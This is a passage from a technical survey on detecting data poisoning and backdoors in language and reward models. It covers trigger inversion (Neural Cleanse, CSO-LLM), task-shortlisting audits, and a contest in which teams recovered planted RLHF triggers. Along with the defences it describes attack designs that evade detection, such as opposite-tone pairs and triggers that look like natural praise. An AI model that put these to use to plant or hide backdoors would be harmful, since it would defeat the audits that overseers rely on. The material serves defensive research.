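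*RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to rewrite twice. Suppose $y_1$ is a reply that mentions the entity. A language model rewrites it to remove the mention, giving $y_0$, and then rewrites $y_0$ to put the mention back, giving $y_1'$. The auditor uses

$$r(x,y_1')-r(x,y_0) \quad\text{instead of}\quad r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)$$

Both replies in the first difference have been through the rewriter, so any consistent side effects, such as tidier grammar or shorter length, mostly cancel. The clumsiness of an irrelevant mention remains, because it comes with the mention itself.

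The auditor can also cancel out the effect of the praise itself by keeping the sentence and changing only the name, so that praise of Coca Cola is compared with the same praise of Pepsi. This is a good way to test whether the preference is for one particular name, but it works poorly as a first test because a poisoned model may favour both names and show only a small difference between them. A comparison with an ordinary reply is more likely to reveal a problem on the first pass.

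After scoring, the auditor should look again at the top few candidates, even if none scores high enough to raise an alarm. For one kind of attack on image generators, *TokenScanner*'s overall score flagged only 80% of poisoned add-ons, but the true trigger was among its top five tokens in 98.3% of cases. Running new probes on those five tokens would take very little work.

### Shortlisting tasks and searching the answers

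*Localize-and-Detect*, by Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, deals with an attack that has no trigger string. The attacker adds 10, 30 or 50 examples of one task, such as writing a short verse, to 1,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. Each added answer contains planted content, which can be a word like "Guatemala", a whole sentence, or any member of a category. The fine-tuned language model then tends to produce that content when asked to do that task. The auditor knows neither the task nor the content, but can query both the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from.

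The list of candidates consists of 141 tasks from a public collection, with up to 30 prompts for each. For every prompt, the base model writes up to 64 tokens. Both models then read this same text, and at each position the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

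The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2\approx0.69$, when they don't overlap. A task's score is its average divergence over all positions and prompts, and the three tasks with the highest scores advance to the next stage.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high score doesn't prove poisoning. Among 108 poisoned Llama models, the target task ranked first in only 12 but was in the top three in 73. In the rest of the models where it didn't rank first, one of the same two tasks did. One was part of the ordinary training data, and the other also ranked in the top three for clean models.

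In the second stage, the auditor samples 90 answers per shortlisted task from each model. The auditor then searches for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers, never appear in the base model's, and contain a word that isn't in the prompt. If one such string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task, the auditor reports poisoning and names the task.

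The researchers tested this on 216 poisoned models, half built on Llama and half on Qwen.

| Result | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Target task in the top three | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Poisoning detected when the auditor is told the task | 64 of 108 | 68 of 108 |
| Full audit names the right task | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |

The full audit also flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It identified the target task for 45 of the 53 Llama models where the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to that task, but for only 11 of the other 55.

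The base-model comparison and the shortlist were both important for avoiding false alarms. When the researchers told the auditor the right task but dropped the comparison, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 Llama models, but it also raised an alarm in 96 of 430 tests on clean models, up from none with the comparison. When they kept the comparison but ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 poisoned ones. In the same run, the three-task shortlist gave 1 false alarm and 55 correct answers. With a longer list, harmless phrases such as "make sure" have more chances to pass the threshold, and the audit then names whichever task scores highest.

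The method depends on the list containing the target task. When the researchers removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task, although the string it found was the planted content or closely related to it. A clean result therefore applies only to the tasks on the list, and an attacker who knows the list can choose a task that isn't on it.

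The audit can miss an attack even when the right task is on the list. The researchers retrained 12 of the poisoned models with 40 or 100 ordinary tasks in the training data instead of 20. The number of correct answers fell from 8 to at most 2 because ordinary tasks filled the shortlist. With a shortlist of ten, it returned to 8. Rewording the prompts lowered the number of correct answers on the full Llama set from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks themselves worked less well on unfamiliar wording. The audit missed one attack that rotated among five names for the same thing, because no single string appeared often enough. It missed another because the base model already used the planted word, "Birds", in verse.

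Access to the weights did not help much by itself. Comparing the internal activations of the fine-tuned and base models put the target task in the top three for only 25 to 29 of the 108 Llama models. Comparing against clean models fine-tuned on the same task did so for all 108. But the best of these signals ranked the task just as high in a clean model trained on it, so it showed what the model had been trained on, not whether the examples were poisoned.

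### When the model outputs only a score

A reward model doesn't produce next-token probabilities to compare or answers to search, so both stages would need replacements, and neither replacement is as good as the original.

For the first stage, the auditor could prepare $n$ pairs of replies for each task and compare the audited model with a matched control. If $g_i$ is the audited model's score gap on pair $i$ and $h_i$ is the control's, a natural score for the task is

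$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\sigma(g_i)-\sigma(h_i)\big|$$

This is the average difference between the two models' Bradley-Terry probabilities. The formula assumes the models use similar scales, which is reasonable for a matched control but not for an unrelated model. In the study by Christian and colleagues, the variance of the one-token scores ranged from under 0.001 in one model to 12 in another. With an unrelated model, the auditor would have to compare rankings instead.

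A matched control is also much harder to obtain than the comparison model in *Localize-and-Detect*, which is the public base model. A reward model's base is a language model, which doesn't produce reward scores to compare. The exception is a model trained by DPO, whose implicit reward is the log ratio between its probabilities and those of the model it started from. The original method could apply to it almost unchanged.

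A bigger difficulty is that a reward model scores only the text it is given. A poisoned language model's probabilities shift towards the planted content even when the text so far doesn't contain it, and the Jensen-Shannon ranking detects this shift. A reward model that favours Coca Cola may score ordinary replies exactly as its control does unless they mention Coca Cola or something similar, so the replacement would probably miss a planted entity. It should work for an attack that flips the labels on a whole topic, because ordinary pairs on that topic would then get different scores.

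The second stage needs another language model to write the replies. The auditor can sample many replies to each prompt, find the one that the audited model and the control each score highest, and search for strings that recur only in the audited model's top-scoring replies. An experiment by Baumgärtner and colleagues suggests that this can work. They had a clean and a poisoned reward model rank replies from a language model in the early rounds of poisoned training. The clean model rarely gave the top rank to a reply that mentioned the target, although such replies were available and the poisoned model preferred them.

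In that experiment, the language model had itself been trained on planted replies, so its replies mentioned the entity fairly often. An ordinary language model might never mention it. If a fraction $q$ of replies contain the entity, the chance that at least one of $N$ does is $1-(1-q)^N$. With 32 replies, that is about 28% for an entity that appears in 1% of replies and 0.3% for one that appears in 0.01%. For the rarer entity, the auditor would need about 30,000 replies to a prompt for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

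The practical solution is to tell the language model which names to mention, but this requires a list of names. *Localize-and-Detect* needs a list of tasks and finds the content without one. An audit of a reward model would usually need lists of both tasks and names. General behaviours are easier to test for, because the auditor can compare the average length or tone of the two sets of favourites without guessing a name.

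### Testing categories before their members

Testing one member of each category, as suggested earlier for a million entities, is the first round of a coarse-to-fine search. The second round tests every member of the categories that score high. With $N$ candidates in $G$ equal categories, of which $k$ go through to the second round, the number of candidates to test is about

$$G+\frac{kN}{G}$$

The number of tests is smallest when $G=\sqrt{kN}$. For a million entities and ten promising categories, that means about 3,200 categories in total and 6,300 tests instead of a million.

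The search works only if the planted preference extends to items similar to the target. It partly did in a test by Baumgärtner and colleagues, where replacing each name with a similar one lowered the poisoned models' win rate by 24.0 points on HH-RLHF, to 63.8%, and by 14.4 points on SHP, to 75.4%.

The smaller drop on SHP might suggest that more of the preference spilled over there. Compared with the clean models, the opposite is true. On HH-RLHF, poisoning had raised the win rate by 65.6 points, and 41.6 of those points survived the swap, or 63%. On SHP it had raised the rate by 25.1 points, and only 10.7 survived, or 43%. (The clean rates are for the original names, so these shares are approximate.)

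The averages hide large differences between entities. The table gives the poisoned models' win rate after each swap, and its last row gives the clean models' average for the original names.

| Target and substitute | HH-RLHF, positive | HH-RLHF, negative | SHP, positive | SHP, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa → FARC | 55.7 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 60.2 |
| Coca Cola → Pepsi | 86.4 | 57.8 | 84.0 | 86.9 |
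| Pfizer → Merck | 85.3 | 45.0 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Planned Parenthood → family planning clinics | 70.8 | 39.0 | 85.7 | 67.8 |
| Refugees → migrants | 91.4 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 85.8 |
| Shell → BP | 67.6 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 74.7 |
| Clean model, original names | 30.5 | 13.9 | 62.1 | 67.4 |

On HH-RLHF, every substitute scored at least 23 points above the clean average, so a coarse search would have had a good chance of noticing all twelve attacks. On SHP, four of the twelve scored below the clean average or within half a point of it. An auditor who tested BP in positive replies would have had no reason to look at other oil companies, and would have missed Shell.

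The spillover may come from the style of the planted text rather than the similarity of the names. The swapped replies kept everything but the name, including the tone and the way the text worked a brand into an unrelated answer, so a poisoned model may have learned to reward that style whatever the name. The test used only similar names, so it would have to be repeated with unrelated ones to separate the two explanations. If an unrelated name also scored high, a coarse search could still reveal that something was wrong, but it would flag nearly every category.

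An attacker can deliberately reduce spillover. The opposite-tone pairs in *Best-of-Venom* reduced it for tone, but only in large numbers. In a smaller attack of 1,000 poisoned pairs, 500 of them opposite-tone, the HH-RLHF models chose the ordinary preferred reply over an opposite-tone mention in only 20.6% of cases. In the full attack of 2,000 pairs, 1,000 of them opposite-tone, they did so in 78.7% of cases. An attacker could presumably do the same for names by adding pairs in which praise of Coca Cola beats praise of Pepsi. This would probably take hundreds of extra pairs, and more to exclude several competitors, which would make the attack easier to find in the training data.

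Some targets have no useful neighbours. An arbitrary trigger string, for example, doesn't belong to a category the way a soft drink does. A preference that depends on a condition may not affect requests where the condition is absent. In *Localize-and-Detect*, only 23 of the 108 poisoned Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers to some task other than the target. For the other 85, an auditor who tested a neighbouring task would probably have seen too little of the content to flag the model.

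## Trigger inversion, from classifiers to reward models

Trigger strings longer than about two tokens are too numerous to test one at a time. Researchers who study image classifiers had the same problem, since a trigger there can be any small patch of pixels. They developed trigger inversion, which uses an optimiser to build a trigger that produces a suspected behaviour. It often works even when the auditor doesn't know which behaviour the attacker planted, because a classifier has a short, complete list of possible outputs to try. A reward model has no such list, and this matters more than the difference between images and text.

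### How Neural Cleanse works

The best-known version of trigger inversion is in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). A backdoor is a trigger together with the behaviour it switches on. *Neural Cleanse* considers backdoors that make a classifier give one label, chosen by the attacker, to any image with the trigger, such as a white square in the corner. The auditor has the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's label.

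Suppose a planted trigger, a square of 16 pixels, makes a classifier label every handwritten digit as a 4. Making it label every digit as a 7 should take a much larger change to the images, because nobody planted a trigger for 7. Neural Cleanse measures how large a change each label requires.

For a given label $y_t$, the optimiser looks for a pattern $\Delta$ (the new pixel colours) and a mask $m$ (how far each pixel is replaced, from 0 to 1). Applying them to an image $x$ gives

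$$x'_{ij}=(1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij}+m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

and the search minimises, over all the clean images,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(y_t,\,f(x'))\big]+\lambda\sum_{ij} m_{ij}$$

The first term is the classifier's error when the desired answer is $y_t$. The second is the size of the mask, roughly the number of pixels replaced. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still made the classifier label more than 99% of the images as $y_t$. Because the mask can take fractional values, ordinary gradient descent works on both parts.

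Searching once per label gives the auditor a mask size for each, and the auditor then checks whether any is abnormally small. In the example below, the 12 for label 4 comes from Wang and colleagues, who recovered it for a real 16-pixel trigger on handwritten digits. The other nine sizes are invented.

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 61 | 48 | 55 | 66 | 12 | 70 | 58 | 52 | 73 | 64 |
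| Distance from median | 1.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 47.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The median size is 59.5. The median of the ten distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 7. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and gives 10.4. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 10.4. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags only label 4.

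The median is a better baseline than the mean because the planted label barely affects it. Label 4 would be only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, since its own small size inflates the standard deviation.

All six poisoned models in the original experiments had an index above 3, and the six matching clean models were all below 2. The method was worse at identifying the target label. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 clean labels along with the target. The recovered patterns are good enough to detect a backdoor, but they don't reliably show what trigger the attacker chose. For one poisoned model from earlier research, the recovered mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the true trigger, and was in a different part of the image.

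### Why the unknown label is manageable

A digit classifier has ten labels, so ten searches cover every label an attacker could have picked. Even for the face model, a search took 14.6 seconds per label on one GPU, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most of the searches early reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

The other labels also serve as a comparison group, showing how large a mask this model needs when nobody has planted a trigger. Since every label's result comes from the same network, trained on the same data, the auditor doesn't need a matched control.

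The comparison works only if most labels are clean. If five of the ten labels above had mask sizes from 11 to 15 and the other five kept theirs (61, 64, 66, 70 and 73), the median would be 38 and the scaled deviation 38.5, so no label would have an index above 1. In the experiments, the test still worked with up to three planted labels out of ten on digits, but it became unreliable above eight out of 43 on traffic signs. The comparison failed there even though the searches still recovered the right patterns.

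Large triggers cause a similar problem. On the traffic signs, once the planted square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image, its mask was no smaller than the clean labels' masks.

### A search finds the kind of trigger it was built for

A mask and pattern describe a patch well, but a trigger can also change the whole image. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested how much this affects scanners. For each of five attacks, they mixed 20 poisoned models with 20 clean ones and measured the fraction of the 40 that each scanner classified correctly. Guessing would give about 0.5.

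| Scanner | Patch, any image | Patch, one class of image only | Nashville photo filter | Toaster photo filter | Slight warping (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, patch setting | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, filter setting | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Scanners built by BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

ABS is a trigger-inversion scanner that also looks for neurons the backdoor has taken over. Its filter setting searches for a simple colour transformation instead of a patch. This suits the Nashville filter, which mainly shifts the values in one colour channel, but not the Toaster filter. With 40 models, even a score of 0.65 is less than two standard errors above guessing, so Neural Cleanse was of little use against attacks other than the one it was designed for.

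The second column is the closest to a problem from earlier in the audit, that a planted preference may apply only in one topic. In that column, the trigger works only on images of one class. Neural Cleanse can handle this by searching every pair of source and target labels, but with 43 labels that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

BEAGLE's own scanners did well on all five attacks, but Cheng and colleagues built each scanner from ten inputs that contained a real trigger for that kind of attack, taken from other models. An auditor who doesn't know the target has no such examples. The usual alternative is to run several searches with different settings and report a backdoor if any succeeds. As Cheng and colleagues point out, this works only if one of the settings happens to fit the attack.

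### From pixels to tokens

Text classifiers have labels too, so most of the method carries over. The loss in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) is nearly the same as the one for images. For each possible label $y_t$, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\neq y_t}\big[\ell(y_t,\,f(x+t))\big]$$

where $x+t$ is the text with a candidate trigger added. But a pixel can become slightly brighter, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token. Gradient descent can still adjust the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but it often ends at a vector that corresponds to no token at all.

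DBS gets round this by treating each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of all tokens. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the method. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US government programme that ran competitions in backdoor detection. A setting called the temperature controls how evenly the weights are spread. If two tokens have raw scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token over 99.99%. A low temperature produces a real token but makes the search likely to get stuck on a poor one, so DBS starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

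Gradient-guided substitution uses real tokens throughout. If the trigger currently has token $a$ in some position, with embedding $e_a$, then swapping it for token $b$ changes the loss by approximately

$$(e_b-e_a)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_a}\mathcal{L}$$

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is not a small change. The search therefore uses the estimate to pick a few hundred promising swaps, then computes their true loss. GCG, the method Christian and colleagues used to find high-scoring answers, works this way.

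PICCOLO, another method from the TrojAI programme, can detect a poisoned classifier without recovering the whole trigger. It finds words that probably belong to the trigger and checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text classifiers, half of them poisoned, it reached an AUC of about 0.9, meaning it gave a poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 90% of the time.

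The final test also has to change for text. Trigger lengths are small whole numbers, so most labels would tie and the median absolute deviation would often be zero. Text scanners usually instead compare how strongly the recovered string pushes the classifier towards each label.

### Words that naturally imply the label

Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review may make a clean classifier label the review positive, even though nobody planted the word as a trigger. A search for a trigger that produces the label "positive" will find hundreds of such words, and they can easily outrank the real trigger.

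Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show how bad this gets. They poisoned a small language model that classifies film reviews, so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" makes it answer "positive". They then added each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and ranked the tokens by the average margin

$$M(z)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(\text{negative}\mid x+z)-p(\text{positive}\mid x+z)\big]$$

where a lower value means a stronger push towards "positive". The top of the list was full of words like "Effective" and "adept", and "seriously" came 830th.

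The obvious remedy is to blacklist positive words, but it's hard to decide how many. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built its blacklist from words that the original model, before fine-tuning, already associated with "positive". A probability threshold of 0.8 removed 3,088 tokens, and 0.65 removed 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. Building the list from the suspect model would be worse, because it would probably have removed the trigger. The poisoned model gave "seriously" on its own at least a 98% probability of being positive.

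CSO-LLM uses a penalty instead. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal activations for a review $x$. Adding a candidate $z$ moves them by $\phi(x+z)-\phi(x)$. For a word like "magnificent", this movement points towards the activations of genuinely positive reviews. For a planted trigger, it mostly doesn't, because the trigger reaches the answer by a different route. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the two directions:

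$$C(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\Big[\cos\big(\phi(x+z)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a negative review and $x'$ a positive one. The search then minimises $J=M+\lambda C$. With $\lambda=50$, the ranking changes completely:

| Token | $M$ | Rank by $M$ | $C$ | $J$ | Rank by $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 1 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 7 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 554 |
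| seriously | 0.798 | 830 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 2 |

To find longer triggers, CSO-LLM keeps the 20 best tokens, tries inserting every other token at every position around them, keeps the 20 best results, and repeats. With a vocabulary of 58,000 English tokens, it tests about 5.9 million candidates per label to reach three tokens, compared with $2\times10^{14}$ for an exhaustive search. The method depends on part of the trigger having some effect alone, as "seriously" did here. A full run on a small two-label model took about 23 hours on one GPU. A faster version, which searches embeddings and doesn't recover the words, took 20 minutes.

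Over eight combinations of model and dataset, the slower version detected the backdoor and identified the correct label in 448 of 480 tests on poisoned models, and it wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models. With the penalty switched off, the same search succeeded in 14 of the 480 tests and flagged 76 of the 80 clean models. Nearly all of the method's success therefore comes from using the penalty to exclude natural associations.

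Attackers can also exploit the penalty. When they used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, CSO-LLM missed all ten poisoned models because the trigger looked like ordinary praise. Li and colleagues note that this attack is easier to notice in other ways, since other positive words also began to activate the backdoor.

The number of labels still matters. With five or more labels, CSO-LLM compares the most suspicious label with the rest. This comparison fails on one of its datasets, which has only two labels, because the median of two numbers lies halfway between them and both get an anomaly index of 0.67 however large the gap is. CSO-LLM therefore uses a fixed threshold when there are few labels. Li and colleagues illustrate how to choose the threshold using ten models known to be clean and ten known to be poisoned, which an auditor may not have.

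### Search objectives for a reward model

Nobody appears to have published a trigger inversion on a reward model, though some work comes close. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives a formal condition for a trigger that reverses a ranking, but it takes the trigger from a known set. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers in models not known to be poisoned, and *RewardExplainer* describes a reward model's preferences in words. The two objectives below therefore adapt the classifier method, and their performance on poisoned reward models is unknown.

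*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRMGuard, the closest tested method, for image models that output numbers, such as the direction of a person's gaze. An attacker can choose any number as the planted output, so the defender has no list of labels to check one by one. DRMGuard instead minimises the variance of the outputs to find a small change to the images that makes the model give the same output for all of them, whatever that output is. It clearly outperformed four classifier defences, including Neural Cleanse, that Du and colleagues adapted to the same models.

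This shows that inversion can work without labels, but the behaviours planted in reward models are different. Rando and Tramèr's trigger changes which of two responses wins. It can do this without giving all responses the same score, so a search for constant scores would probably miss it.

To find a trigger of that kind, the auditor can take $n$ preference pairs with a known ranking and search for a string $t$ in the prompt that reverses them:

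$$\min_t\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i+t,\,y_i^-)-r(x_i+t,\,y_i^+)\big)$$

This is the reward model's training loss with the two responses swapped. The optimiser changes only the string and keeps the model's parameters fixed. The loss depends on the size of the score gap as well as its direction, so it can guide the optimiser before any ranking flips. Rando and Tramèr measured the same gap in their poisoned models, because counting wrong rankings doesn't fully capture how strong an attack is.

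To find a favoured name or phrase, the auditor can search for a string $s$ that raises the score of responses to many different prompts:

$$\max_s\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,\,y_i+s)-r(x_i,\,y_i)\big]$$

Reversing the sign gives a search for a disfavoured phrase. Using many prompts at once matters because a string that scores well on only one may simply be a good answer to that prompt.

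An auditor with the weights can use gradient-guided substitution in both searches. An auditor with only scores could extend strings token by token, as CSO-LLM does. For a three-token trigger and a vocabulary of 128,000, this method would test about 13 million candidates. Testing each on 50 pairs takes 1.3 billion scores, or roughly 60 days on one GPU at 250 scores a second. Testing every two-token string the same way would take about 200 years.

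### Each objective assumes a behaviour

Neural Cleanse can try every possible label, so it doesn't need to guess which one is the target. A search on a reward model, however, covers only the behaviour specified in the search objective. The table shows what each search would probably find for some targets that researchers have planted.

| Planted target | Search for a prompt string that reverses pairs | Search for a response string that raises scores |
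|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" in the prompt makes harmful replies win | Could find it, if the pairs compare harmful and harmless replies | Misses it |
| Questions beginning with "How" favour longer replies | Could find it, if the pairs differ in length | Misses it |
| Longer replies win on every prompt | Misses it, since there is no trigger | May find that any filler works |
| Replies that praise Coca Cola win | Misses it, since the prompt doesn't matter | Could find the name, if adding it to an ordinary reply is enough |

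An auditor has to guess the attacker's target when choosing pairs. Searching with harmlessness pairs assumes that the attacker wanted harmful replies to score higher than harmless ones. To also cover honesty, length and political slant, the auditor would need a separate set of pairs and a separate search for each.

Searches on language models usually make the same kind of assumption. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), a model has to propose triggers that might be hidden in itself, but its instructions already describe the behaviour the trigger causes, such as answering requests it should refuse. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) have the auditor name the type of security flaw to look for. They also explain that searching for the trigger and the behaviour together is difficult in language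 models because the combined loss swings so much during optimisation that the search doesn't settle on either.

Even an auditor who guesses correctly must decide how strong an effect to look for. Neural Cleanse keeps only patterns that work on over 99% of images. At 0.5% poison, Rando and Tramèr's trigger failed on 44% of pairs, leaving the harmless reply ahead. A search requiring 99% success would reject this trigger and continue until it found another string that happened to work better. Lowering the threshold to 50% would admit the real trigger, but also many strings that nobody planted.

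Some of those strings would have an innocent explanation, like "magnificent" in a film review. If the prompt ends with "Give me the worst answer you can", a good reward model should reverse its usual ranking, because the user asked for the worse reply. A version of the CSO-LLM penalty might help exclude such strings. The auditor could write some explicit instructions of this kind, record how they move the reward model's activations, and penalise candidate strings that move them in the same direction. A trigger written as a natural instruction would probably escape this search, as "fabulous magnificent" did.

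### A single score has no comparison group

Suppose the search finds a five-token string that reverses 60% of the pairs. In a classifier, the auditor could compare this result with how hard it was to reach the other labels, but a reward model gives only one result. The median of one number is the number itself, so its distance from the median is zero and the anomaly index is zero divided by zero. Searching for both a string that raises scores and one that lowers them gives two results, but this doesn't help because both would always get an index of 0.67.

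The size of an effect is not much help either. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used an optimiser to search for high-scoring responses to 100 prompts on a leading public reward model with no known backdoor. The gibberish it found scored 43.8 on average, while answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5. Random tokens scored −3.4, so the model doesn't reward nonsense in general. An auditor who treated extreme scores like these as proof of poisoning would probably flag every reward model.

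There are several ways to build a comparison group, all with drawbacks.

The auditor can run the same search on matched control models and compare the results. If the audited model is clean and comparable to the $k$ controls, it has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of giving the most extreme result by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 controls, each trained from the same base on similar data. Making controls by fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data would take less compute, but they might keep the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four image classifiers poisoned through their training data on clean data, the triggers still worked at least 93% of the time.

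**Other behaviours.** The auditor can write ten objectives for ten different behaviours and treat them like a classifier's labels. But behaviours, unlike the labels of a digit classifier, aren't all the same kind of thing. The clean reward model in *RLHFPoison* preferred the longer reply in 41.5% of pairs, so making it prefer longer replies more often than not requires only a small change. Reversing a strong preference for harmless replies requires a much larger one. An outlier might therefore just be the easiest behaviour to change. The list would also be incomplete, so it might omit the planted behaviour.

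To look for a favoured entity, the auditor can restrict the response search to a list of names and compare each name with the rest. This restores a proper comparison group, with thousands of members if necessary. However, the auditor has to list the candidates again, and avoiding that is the main advantage of inversion.

CSO-LLM also suggests a way to test a search before relying on it. To choose the method's settings, Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model and plant a known trigger, "nb cf", in some of them. An auditor could do the same with a reward model, using a trigger that reverses its preferences on harmlessness pairs, and count how often the search recovers the trigger. If the search recovers 9 out of 10 planted triggers, then finding nothing in the original model is fairly good evidence against a backdoor of that type and strength. The test can't measure how often the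 search would raise a false alarm on a clean model, because every copy starts from a model that may already be poisoned.

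## What trigger searches have recovered from language models

The best evidence on whether trigger searches work comes from language models, because researchers have planted many triggers in them and measured how many a search can find. Most of the people searching knew the planted behaviour in advance and had to find only the trigger. They could usually find some string that produced the behaviour, but finding the attacker's own string was much harder. The clearest successes relied on help that an auditor wouldn't normally have.

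### Five models poisoned through human feedback

The contest described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the reward-model problem. The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by RLHF on a harmlessness dataset, poisoning 25% of each copy's data with a different trigger. When its trigger follows a harmful question, each model answers instead of refusing.

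Contestants knew this behaviour and knew that all five models were poisoned. They also received a clean reward model, trained on the same dataset without the poison, to measure how harmful an answer was. If $r$ is the clean reward model and $\pi_j(x)$ is the answer from language model $j$ to question $x$, the task was to find a string $t$ of 5 to 15 tokens that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,r(x,\;\pi_j(x+t))\,\big]$$

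A month before the deadline, the organisers added two hints: the triggers contained no spaces, and some were readable English.

Twelve teams made valid submissions. The table gives the average reward on a private test set, where lower means more harmful. The last column shows how much the best submitted string lowered the reward, as a share of how much the planted trigger lowered it.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | Best submission added | Best submitted string | Share of planted effect |
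|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | primitiveVigentDragakh | 66% |
| A run of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Shares part of the punctuation | 98% |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | broL4bbIll | 97% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | Shares no token with the trigger | 123% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | GlobalWarmingIsReal | 98% |

One contestant, Krystof Mitka, also found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. The teams recovered one trigger in full, another except for its exclamation mark, and recognisable pieces of two more. Nobody found anything close to "CalatheaOrnata", although it had the strongest effect of the five.

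The two best entries, from Mitka and a team called TML, relied on comparing the five models with one another. All five started from the same base, so a token's embedding should differ most between models when the token belongs to one model's trigger. For each pair of models, TML ranked the 32,001 tokens by the distance between the two models' embeddings of each token and kept the top 1,000. A token stayed on a model's list only if it made the top 1,000 in all four of that model's comparisons. This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, "CalatheaOrnata". For the first four, it cut the number of possible five-token strings from $3.4\times10^{22}$ to less than a billion. TML then started with random tokens, replaced them one at a time, and kept each change that lowered the reward.

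Mitka used a similar filter and some guesswork. In the last model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase, a guess that would have been harder without the hint about readable English.

The third-placed team, Cod, used a genetic algorithm instead of comparing models. The algorithm repeatedly mutated and recombined the strings that made harmful answers most likely. The example answers came from another poisoned model, which Rando and Tramèr had released earlier. Summed over the five models, Cod's strings had 65% of the planted triggers' effect, compared with 91% for TML and 84% for Mitka. Cod's string had almost no effect on the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model.

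Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several models that started from the same embeddings but were poisoned differently. They chose the 25% poisoning rate to make the triggers strong, and they leave open whether the same methods would work at lower rates.

The embedding comparison doesn't use the model's outputs, so an auditor could try it on a reward model. The natural baseline is the public language model that the reward model was built from. But ordinary preference data also moves embeddings, and without sister models the auditor would have trouble telling trigger tokens from tokens that are common in the data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger tokens would probably move much less than they did in the contest.

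### Strings that work without being planted

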